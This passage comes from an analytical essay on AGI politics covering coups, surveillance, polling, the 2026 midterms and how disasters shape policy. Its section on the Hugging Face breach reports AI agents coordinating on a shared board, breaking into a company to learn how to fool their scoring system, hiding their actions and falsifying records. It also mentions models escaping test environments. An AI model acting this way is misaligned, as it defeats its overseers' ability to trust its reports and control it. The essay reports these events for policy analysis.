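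There are good objections to this argument. Armies buy equipment slowly and may keep people in charge of weapons for ordinary military reasons. They could buy AI from several companies so no single developer or commander controls all of it. Honest officials could use AI to detect a plot. A plotter would also have to trust systems that companies do not yet fully control, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, and would be in great danger if those systems did not follow orders. Coups have also been very rare in rich, established democracies, so Singh's cases provide little direct evidence about the United States. Davidson and colleagues could answer that coups are rare there partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to take part, and that they expect AI to remove this protection.

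For these reasons, a coup in the next few years is unlikely, but most of them depend on choices that governments have yet to make. The principle that Trump and Xi endorsed in Shenzhen, that humans should always be involved in military decisions, would not be enough, because the person approving each strike could be the one leading the coup. The safeguard Singh describes depends on many people being able to refuse, so a useful rule would require approval from several people who do not answer to the same leader.

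### Surveillance and the strength of the state

AI already helps the Chinese government control its population. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues combined records of unrest across China with local governments' contracts for facial-recognition systems. After unrest in an area, its police bought more of these systems. Something else, such as a new local leader, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers used weather, which affects how much people protest, as an instrument for unrest. They also found that weather which usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition.

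The companies that won these contracts then developed more new software, for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Repression and innovation can therefore support each other, at least for a time, which contradicts the hope that autocracies will fall behind in AI because they restrict freedom. But facial recognition only helps police find people, and someone still has to arrest them, so the study does not show that a ruler could do without loyal officers. It also covers only one technology in one country whose state was already strong.

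The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that free societies exist in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to enforce laws and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. The state could become too strong by using AGI to watch everyone, or too weak if companies and private groups became so capable that people no longer needed or obeyed the government. They examine these dangers in the decisions of individual officials, the organisation of government agencies, and elections and other ways citizens influence the state.

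This theory is a useful correction to research on oil and coups, which is mostly about states with too much power over their citizens, but it is less useful for prediction because it allows movement in both directions and does not give the width of the corridor. Bullock and colleagues also describe evidence that better AI does not automatically strengthen a state. In one tax department, an AI system identified fraudulent companies that inspectors confirmed did not exist, but officials were slow to act because they had no procedure for doing so. To predict which way a country will move, researchers could compare how quickly its police, courts and private companies learn to use the same systems. A country whose police adopt AI years before its courts do is in more danger of despotism than of collapse.

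### When the shock reaches most workers

The studies of job loss described here all compare people or places that a shock hit hard with others that it hit less, so they cannot measure an effect that both groups share. If AI moved the vote by 8 points in every district and by another 3 in the most exposed ones, a study designed like that of Autor and colleagues would find only the 3-point difference. This problem is manageable when a shock affects a few industries, but it could hide most of the effect of AGI.

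Workers as a whole also kept their bargaining power after past shocks. Furniture workers in North Carolina lost their jobs, but employers still needed nurses, drivers and engineers, and the government still needed the taxes those workers paid. Rulers of oil states needed soldiers, as did the officers who plotted coups. No dataset includes a country where neither employers nor rulers still needed most people, so the estimates cannot simply be scaled up to a world with AGI.

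These studies could underestimate or overestimate the political effects of job losses from AI. Chinese imports hurt a minority of Americans, and race divided their response. Job losses that also reached lawyers, managers and civil servants could unite a much larger and better-connected group, and produce a faster reaction than any of these studies found. But if AI could already do their work, employers would lose very little from a strike. The evidence from trade and robots is therefore most useful for the period when AI has replaced many workers but employers and governments still need most of the others. Citizens would then have a strong reason to demand a share of the gains and the power to insist on it.

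## Surveys, experiments and elections

Votes after a factory closes show how people react to a loss they have already suffered. Surveys can record what people think about AI before many of them have lost their jobs to it, and the US midterm elections of November 2026 gave voters a chance to act on those opinions. But people will answer almost any question a pollster asks, even about subjects that would never affect their vote.

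### What people say about AI

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in late June 2026 about how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Seventy-one percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

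An Associated Press-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing "too fast" and 8% think it is "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for not slowing down.

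Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about it, and in South Korea only 16% were. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveyed people online, so the Chinese respondents were probably richer and more urban than the country as a whole. Some may also have been reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. If even half of the gap is real, the Chinese government is under much less domestic pressure than the US government to accept limits on AI.

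### How wording changes the answers

About half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. An October CNBC poll asked whether companies should pause or keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55% wanted companies to keep going and 27% favoured a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). The results may differ partly because MAGA supporters are only part of the Republican Party. The questions also differed, and someone who thought AI was developing too fast could still oppose a pause in the CNBC poll because Congress would be working on regulations either way.

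In spring 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a pause across several wordings. The research organisation Rethink Priorities used a wording it considered more neutral and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Wording may have changed support by up to ten points, but supporters outnumbered opponents two to one even in the Rethink Priorities poll.

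Survey questions can also hide a conflict between two things people want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026. Americans wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely, yet most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A government could do both only if China slowed down too. Gallup asked about a trade-off in 2025, and 80% preferred to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. This shows that people will accept a delay, but they might answer differently if it meant losing to China.

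### Party and salience

Until recently, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, who are more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
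| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it has hardly changed among moderates in both parties. This fits the idea that committed partisans take their views from party leaders, which Bloom and Makridis's data on job worries also suggested. Leicht had already argued in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that the technology elite's alliance with Republicans could turn Democrats against AI, and that a backlash might come as early as the midterms.

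Views on regulation have divided much less. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling organisation, finds that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) want more. However, Americans still give AI a lower priority than inflation and the economy. As long as they do, a politician who ignores the majority who want more regulation may lose few votes.

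### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and then compare their answers. This can show whether an argument changed people's minds, which ordinary polls cannot do because people who have heard a lot about AI may differ in other ways from people who have not.

Telling people that AI will soon transform work seems to change their policy views very little. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told groups of Americans that this would happen by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave another group no date. The forecasts made people only slightly more worried about their jobs, and support for retraining programmes and a universal basic income hardly changed. This suggests that forecasts of AGI may not create demand for new policies before people lose work.

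Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with 10,800 participants in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about nearer problems such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more. Warning about extinction therefore does not seem to draw attention away from other harms, but making people more afraid does not necessarily make them more likely to support a particular law.

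Effects like these usually fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults discuss political issues with chatbots. A month later, 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions remained. A paragraph in a survey gives people less to remember than a conversation does, so its effect may fade faster.

Voters also hear arguments from both sides. In experiments on other subjects, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that two opposing arguments of similar strength tended to cancel out. An experiment in which people heard only about competition with China would probably overstate that argument's effect in a real campaign, where opponents would answer with job losses or rogue AI agents. A more useful experiment would give some people one argument, some the other and some both, then ask for everyone's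 views immediately and again a month later.

### What officials think

A few officials may make the first important decisions about AGI before most voters have heard of them, so officials' opinions could matter more than the public's. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (2025), by Sophia Hatz and colleagues, reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became popular. Most officials supported government oversight of AI, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Democrats were more consistently in favour, but Republican support grew into a majority between the two surveys, which shows that officials' views can change within a year. Republican officials' views may have changed again since then, as concern among Republican voters has fallen by ten points.

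Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI to test what would get their attention. Stories worked at least as well as expert information in getting legislators to engage with the material. This suggests that one memorable case can influence a legislature as much as a technical report, even on a technical subject.

Politicians can also misjudge what voters want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in 2018 that American politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. If legislators make the same mistake about AI, they may underestimate support for regulation until an election reveals it.

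National security officials rarely take part in surveys, so researchers often have to study the public instead. Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both elites and ordinary people, and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. Experiments on the public are therefore a reasonable guide to officials as a group, but a poor one to a single president, who could decide the matter alone.

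### Does opinion change policy?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known evidence that American public opinion has little influence. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed national policy changes, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. The government adopted about 45% of the proposals that four in five affluent people (those at the 90th percentile of income) favoured, and 18% of those that only one in five favoured. After accounting for the views of affluent people and organised interest groups, Gilens and Page estimated that middle-income people had almost no influence.

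The result is weaker than it sounds. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham and colleagues used the same data and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that Gilens and Page's statistical model tends to underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens. The best-supported finding is that American government changes slowly. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened less than half the time.

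Legislators respond more to public opinion when voters are paying attention. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion and law on 39 policies across the American states in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). Policy followed opinion more closely on prominent issues, although it matched the majority's view only about half the time overall. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why business does well on less prominent issues. When few voters are watching, politicians rely on companies for expertise and face little risk in doing what the companies ask.

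Many people know about the data centre planned near their home, but very few follow how companies test an AI model before releasing it. Legislators are therefore likely to respond to the public first on data centres, while companies keep more influence over technical rules. Disagreement between the companies could reduce that influence, because a legislator who wants strict rules can now get expert help from Anthropic's side.

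### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. The Associated Press's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result to frustration over high prices, the Iran war and government corruption. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who wants much stronger regulation of AI, later put the Democrats' total at 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of 435 House seats. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026) describes the victory as also a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors.

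The polls support only part of these claims. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that in the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, and about four in ten said they voted to express opposition to Trump. The two polls do not conflict, because voters can call several issues major factors but name only one as the top issue. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly Republican.

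*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 Americans. Among opponents of local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link between opposing data centres and voting Democratic remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, so some voters may have chosen the candidate first and adopted the opinion afterwards. Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of opinion about AGI, because when respondents explained their views, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

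Votes on data centres are better evidence, because they separate the issue from the candidates. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting construction, including an outright ban in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo. Such measures are more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are organised, so the results probably overstate opposition elsewhere. But they show that opposition is strong enough to produce binding rules when voters can decide directly.

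Exit polls also miss people who stayed at home. The National Memo's *Poll* (2026) reports that more Republican voters from 2024 stayed at home than Democratic voters, and that only about 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat, compared with 5% in 2024. It also says that people misremember their past votes when the incumbent disappoints them. If anger about AI kept some Republicans at home, an exit poll would not detect it.

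Researchers could get stronger evidence by measuring how far the vote moved in districts where a company had proposed a data centre and comparing it with similar districts where no company had. They would have to account for existing differences between the districts, because companies choose sites for cheap land and electricity. Democrats also gained across the country, and this comparison, like Autor and colleagues' study, would miss any effect that AI had everywhere.

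### The AI industry's money

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. Public First, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped fund, wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports their spending and early results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided.

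| Network | Spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

These success rates are weak evidence about the influence of money, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without help, it could expect about 39 of those 40 to win anyway. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the candidate they spent the most to support in the general election, Republican senator Darline Graham, lost.

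The networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who designed New York's AI law, lost although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million against him. Research on advertising makes this less surprising. Alexander Coppock and colleagues tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign and found that the average one changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point. Spending may matter more in primaries, because voters cannot rely on party labels, but one race with heavy spending on both sides cannot show how much more.

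The victory over Bores also hurt the industry's fundraising. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected. The network also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship but publicly supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Political spending may still influence legislators who fear being defeated as Bores was. Researchers could test this by comparing how members with and without the networks' support vote on AI bills, after matching them by party, district and earlier record.

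Even if Congress is frightened or willing to act, the President has promised to veto legislation from the Democrats. With 56 senators, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin therefore expects narrower bipartisan measures, such as whistleblower protection, to have a better chance than a strong general law. The new Congress will also test the research on salience. It will have followed voters only on the part of AI they can see if it limits the burdens that data centres place on their neighbours but leaves the testing of frontier models to the companies.

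## Accidents and policy change

Few voters follow how companies test AI models, but a serious accident can bring the subject to public attention within a day. Political scientists call such an accident a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. These events sometimes lead to major laws and sometimes change almost nothing.

### Three theories

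John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy. He concluded that policy changes when officials recognise a problem, a proposal is ready and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. Specialists often develop a proposal for years, then attach it to whatever problem is in the news. The opportunity usually passes quickly. On this theory, an accident leads to a new law only if a proposal already exists and the people who could block it let it through. The law may also fit the accident badly, because specialists developed the proposal for a different problem.

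Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explain why policy stays the same for long periods and then changes suddenly. Congress can attend to only a few subjects at once, so it leaves most of them to small groups of officials, legislators and companies, who make minor adjustments. When outsiders start to see a subject differently, other committees, courts and state governments take it up, and policy can change a lot quickly. Researchers can use the theory to decide which signs to look for, such as a change in the tone of press coverage or other committees claiming the subject, but not to predict when a sudden change will come.

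Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He found that a disaster changes policy mainly when organised groups can use it. Earthquake scientists and engineers had long pressed the US Congress for safety measures, so each earthquake gave them a chance to be heard. No comparable group pressed for protection against hurricanes, which led to less debate about prevention. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups could show the public oil-covered seabirds, and within 17 months Congress passed an oil spill law it had been debating for well over a decade.

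### What past disasters changed

Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, led to the American drug law of 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating high drug prices since 1959, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had already weakened his bill. His staff then told the Washington Post about Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration who had refused to approve thalidomide. President Kennedy signed a stronger bill less than three months after the story appeared. The new law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. But thalidomide's problem was that it was unsafe, and an existing law had allowed Kelsey to keep it off the market. Kefauver's main proposals on prices and patents did not survive. The 1962 law is the clearest support for Kingdon's claim that a disaster can carry a proposal written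 for another problem.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 killed nobody, but it changed how the United States regulated nuclear plants. Three months before the accident, a government task force had recommended emergency planning zones around reactors. President Carter's commission on the accident called for better planning, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the zones in 1980. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered in the five years before the accident, and Baumgartner and Jones found that press coverage of nuclear power had turned negative well before 1979. A study that started with the accident would therefore blame it, as people often do, for ending the construction of nuclear plants, when the decline was already under way.

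The 1986 Chernobyl disaster affected nuclear policy differently in Italy and France. In Italy, the small Radical Party and environmental groups could use a procedure that lets 500,000 voters call a referendum. Large majorities voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy had closed its plants by 1990. France had no such procedure, its main parties supported nuclear power, and it kept building reactors. Within five months of the disaster, governments agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. The agreement is an encouraging precedent for the US-China channel on AI incidents, though Chernobyl's fallout had already crossed many borders.

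A terrible event may not change the law, even when a proposal is ready and the public supports it, if organised opponents can still block it. After 20 children and six adults were murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, Senators Joe Manchin and Pat Toomey proposed extending federal background checks on gun buyers. Polls put support for such checks at about 90%, but the National Rifle Association strongly opposed the proposal. In April 2013 the proposal won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Federal law changed little, although New York had passed a strict gun law within five weeks of the shooting.

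### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation organisation METR, later told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. The agents were supposed to work separately, but *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that they were trying to fool the system that scored their performance, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. They also looked for ways to hide what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified records of actions, though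 METR described the falsification as small-scale.

The breach meets only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and the public and most officials learned of it at about the same time. But it harmed only a few technology companies, and the public saw no victims. The 2017 Equifax breach, which exposed the personal data of about 147 million Americans, hurt far more people, yet Congress responded by making credit freezes free and passed no general law on data security.

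### From July to December

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outside customers. The breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. Two days is also very little time to write such a bill, so the two representatives seem to have attached an existing idea to a new problem, as legislators did in 1962.

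Organised groups moved almost as quickly. At the end of July, dozens of them, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked Congress to investigate, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. More disclosures kept the story in the news. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breaches by their own agents, and that journalists found OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate.

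In early September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving AI could cause human extinction. That week Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation of OpenAI. OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three senators, including the Republican leader John Thune, were negotiating a bipartisan bill, which people familiar with the talks attributed largely to Coxon's resignation. If they were right, Coxon's warning did more to start the talks than the breach did directly, though the breach may have made the warning easier to believe.

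California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. Neither requires companies to have an audit. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to carry out parts of the laws about a year early and asked experts to consider stronger measures, including a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The experts' recommendations, published in November, would make independent testing mandatory, let the state order an emergency shutdown and allow it to cap the use of AI to build better AI. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their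 testing environments as a reason for the changes.

The White House preferred voluntary measures, including the accord with six technology companies. Congress held more hearings and drafted more bills after the summer, but passed no general AI safety law. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus, whose aims include helping Congress respond quickly to incidents. But some incoming committee leaders, wanting to protect their own committees' powers, lobbied against a special panel on AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Baumgartner and Jones would expect both reactions when an issue spreads beyond the people who used to handle it.

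*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious federal proposals that existed by early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how quickly capabilities grow. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

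Kingdon's theory best explains why California acted and the federal government did not. Both had proposals and knew about the breach, but California's governor and legislature wanted new rules, whereas President Trump opposed anything that could hold the industry back. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a broader bill that included a kill switch. He is now widely expected to run for president, so his ambitions may have changed his mind as much as the breach did. However, researchers can easily fit the theory to any outcome, because they can always say afterwards that the politics were favourable wherever a law passed. To predict the next law, they would have to say in advance who can block it and what would change their minds.

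### How much the breach changed

Much of what happened after July had started before then. The table shows how far three measures had progressed when OpenAI made its disclosure.

| Measure | Before 21 July | By early December |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Had passed the state Senate and one Assembly committee | Law, with some deadlines brought forward |
| The federal FRONTIER Act | Grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state rules for three years | Revised to leave stronger state laws in place, but not passed |
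| Federal review of new models | Voluntary, under a June executive order | White House had also set a deadline of 31 December for companies to hire outside auditors |

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in February 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version that gave companies civil immunity for harms caused by AI that an approved private body had certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators removed this protection and later dropped a planned state safety commission. The final law lets courts consider an audit but does not treat it as conclusive.

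The votes do not show a clear effect either. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the bill passed the state Senate by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, and no senator voted against the final version in August. The breach may have won over the opponents, but the bill had also changed. Assembly committees approved it by 11 to 2 on 1 July and 11 to 3 on 13 August, so opposition in committee did not fall. If an informed observer on 1 July would have given the bill an 80% chance of becoming law, the breach could have added at most 20 percentage points.

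California's legislative calendar could also explain the timing. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* notes that legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills as their session ended on 31 August. Some of these concerned children's use of chatbots or employers' use of automated decisions, which have little to do with rogue agents. The governor had until the end of September to sign or veto the bills, so a cluster of new AI laws would have appeared that month even without the breach.

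The breach is more likely to have caused the later policy changes. Newsom's September order went beyond the laws he had just signed, and the November recommendations dealt directly with models that escape. The changes to the FRONTIER Act are harder to attribute because several events occurred between the June draft and the revised bill: the breach, Coxon's resignation, a Democratic victory in the midterms and a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. The breach may also have contributed to some of the other events. If Coxon resigned because of it, for example, a study that treated his resignation as a separate cause would underestimate the breach's effect.

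Researchers could estimate the breach's effect better by comparing AI security bills with other AI bills. Suppose 30% of California's AI security bills became law in 2025 and 60% in 2026, while the share for other AI bills rose from 40% to 50%. Researchers who looked only at the security bills would attribute the full rise of 30 percentage points to the breach. Subtracting the 10-point rise among the other bills would leave 20. This estimate could be too low if the breach made legislators more willing to pass AI bills of every kind. The bills from the two years would also have to be similar enough to compare.

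Because most American state legislatures meet for only part of the year, researchers could also compare states that were in session after the breach with states that had similar bills but had already adjourned. If the adjourned states pass those bills in 2027, the breach mainly affected when the other states acted. Comparing countries would help show which institutions turn alarm into law, as comparing Italy and France after Chernobyl does. These comparisons could not measure the breach's total effect, because every government heard the same news.

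Predictions recorded before an accident would be the most useful evidence. Forecasters could publish a monthly probability for each major AI bill, so that a jump just after an incident would show how much they thought it mattered. Researchers could also register what each theory predicts. Kingdon's theory implies that most bills that pass after an accident will have been drafted before it. Birkland's implies that policy will change more on subjects where campaigners are already organised. A law that passed without an earlier draft or an organised campaign would be evidence against both theories.

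### Would a worse accident bring strong regulation?

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told the Senate that the recent incidents were warning shots, harms small enough to recover from but alarming enough to prompt action. Wiblin thinks changing Trump's mind or overriding his veto would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face breach. It could be a similar breach that interrupts services people use, or something far worse, such as the loss of critical infrastructure. He expects that after such an event the public would be angrier and the typical legislator in the debate would know less about AI, so he wants experts to draft good legislation now.

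The history supports his advice about drafting more than his hope that a shock would overcome the opposition. Legislators in 1962 used the bill they already had, and New York's gun law shows how fast a willing government can act. But Sandy Hook did not produce a Senate majority large enough to pass background checks, and overriding a veto of an AI bill would take even more votes. A bill proposed after a worse AI accident would face weaker opposition in one respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic say they want rules. It is uncertain whether they would still support a law that stopped them from training new models.

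A shock can also produce bad law. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted before them. Few members of Congress had time to study it. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht warns that disruption from AI could lead to reckless policies, including a hasty nationalisation that leaves power in very few hands. He also thinks there may be so many alarms that officials cannot tell which ones matter. Careful drafting reduces the risk of reckless policies, but legislators may still choose a draft that an intelligence agency or a company has ready.

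Harsher penalties could also make companies more secretive. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, it faced a Senate investigation and lawsuits from a campaign group and, in November, California's attorney general, so other companies may decide to say as little as possible. Senator Andy Kim has already raised the concern that many incidents never become public. As a partial remedy, California's experts want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and want whistleblower protection to cover contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Such rules work only if someone outside the company can find out what it failed to report.

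The risk of a faster race depends partly on whose AI causes the harm. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did, but Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. Sputnik sped up American research because it showed that a rival was ahead, which an accident at an American laboratory would not show. But if an AI system accidentally shut down a power grid, armies would learn that they could use one to do so deliberately. An attack by a Chinese system would more likely lead to a larger American military programme than to limits on American companies.

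Even a good law might come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress acted as quickly as it did on thalidomide, the main rules would begin about 21 months after the accident, close to when some developers expect AGI. The Commerce Secretary would gain the power to halt a model almost immediately after the law passed, but the President can fire the Secretary, and if Congress had passed the law over Trump's veto, the Secretary would be working for a president who opposed it.

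## Case studies of governments and AI companies since 2025

Governments can gain control over AI developers without passing a law, by using contracts, export rules and private agreements. The US government has used all three since the start of 2026. There are too few such cases to analyze statistically, so researchers have to examine each one closely.

### Process tracing

Process tracing tests explanations of a single case against the evidence each would leave, such as drafts, letters and dates. For each piece of evidence, a researcher estimates how likely it would be if an explanation were true and how likely if it were false. The ratio of these two probabilities measures how strongly the evidence supports or weakens the explanation. If the ratio is close to one, the evidence barely changes how likely the explanation is, however dramatic it looks.

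Suppose a researcher sees a 30% chance that lobbying made a president weaken an order. She then learns that his staff rewrote the main passage the night after executives telephoned him. She thinks this would happen 80% of the time if lobbying was the cause and 20% of the time if it was not, so the evidence is four times likelier if the hypothesis is true. Her new probability is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

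Some evidence is much better at ruling out a hypothesis than confirming it, or the reverse. Complete records showing that no executive had contacted the White House would almost rule out lobbying, but a record of one call would prove little, because executives often call presidents. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because a hypothesis has to pass it to survive but gains little support by passing. A note from the president ordering the change because an executive had asked for it would be a "smoking gun", which would almost prove the hypothesis. The absence of such a note would mean little, because few people write such things down.

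### Absorption, capture or bargaining

There are three main hypotheses about who will control AGI development. Under absorption, the state takes over the important decisions, whether or not it buys the companies. Under capture, the companies decide what the state does about AI. Under bargaining, each side has something the other needs, and they settle disputes case by case. The table shows the evidence that each hypothesis predicts.

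| | Absorption | Capture | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to government demands | Companies end up meeting them | Companies get them weakened or dropped | Each side gives something up |
| How restrictions develop | They last and spread to other companies | They fall on companies without influence | They end when a company makes concessions |
| What the rules look like | Compulsory and uniform | Voluntary, on the companies' terms | Different for each company, and often revised |

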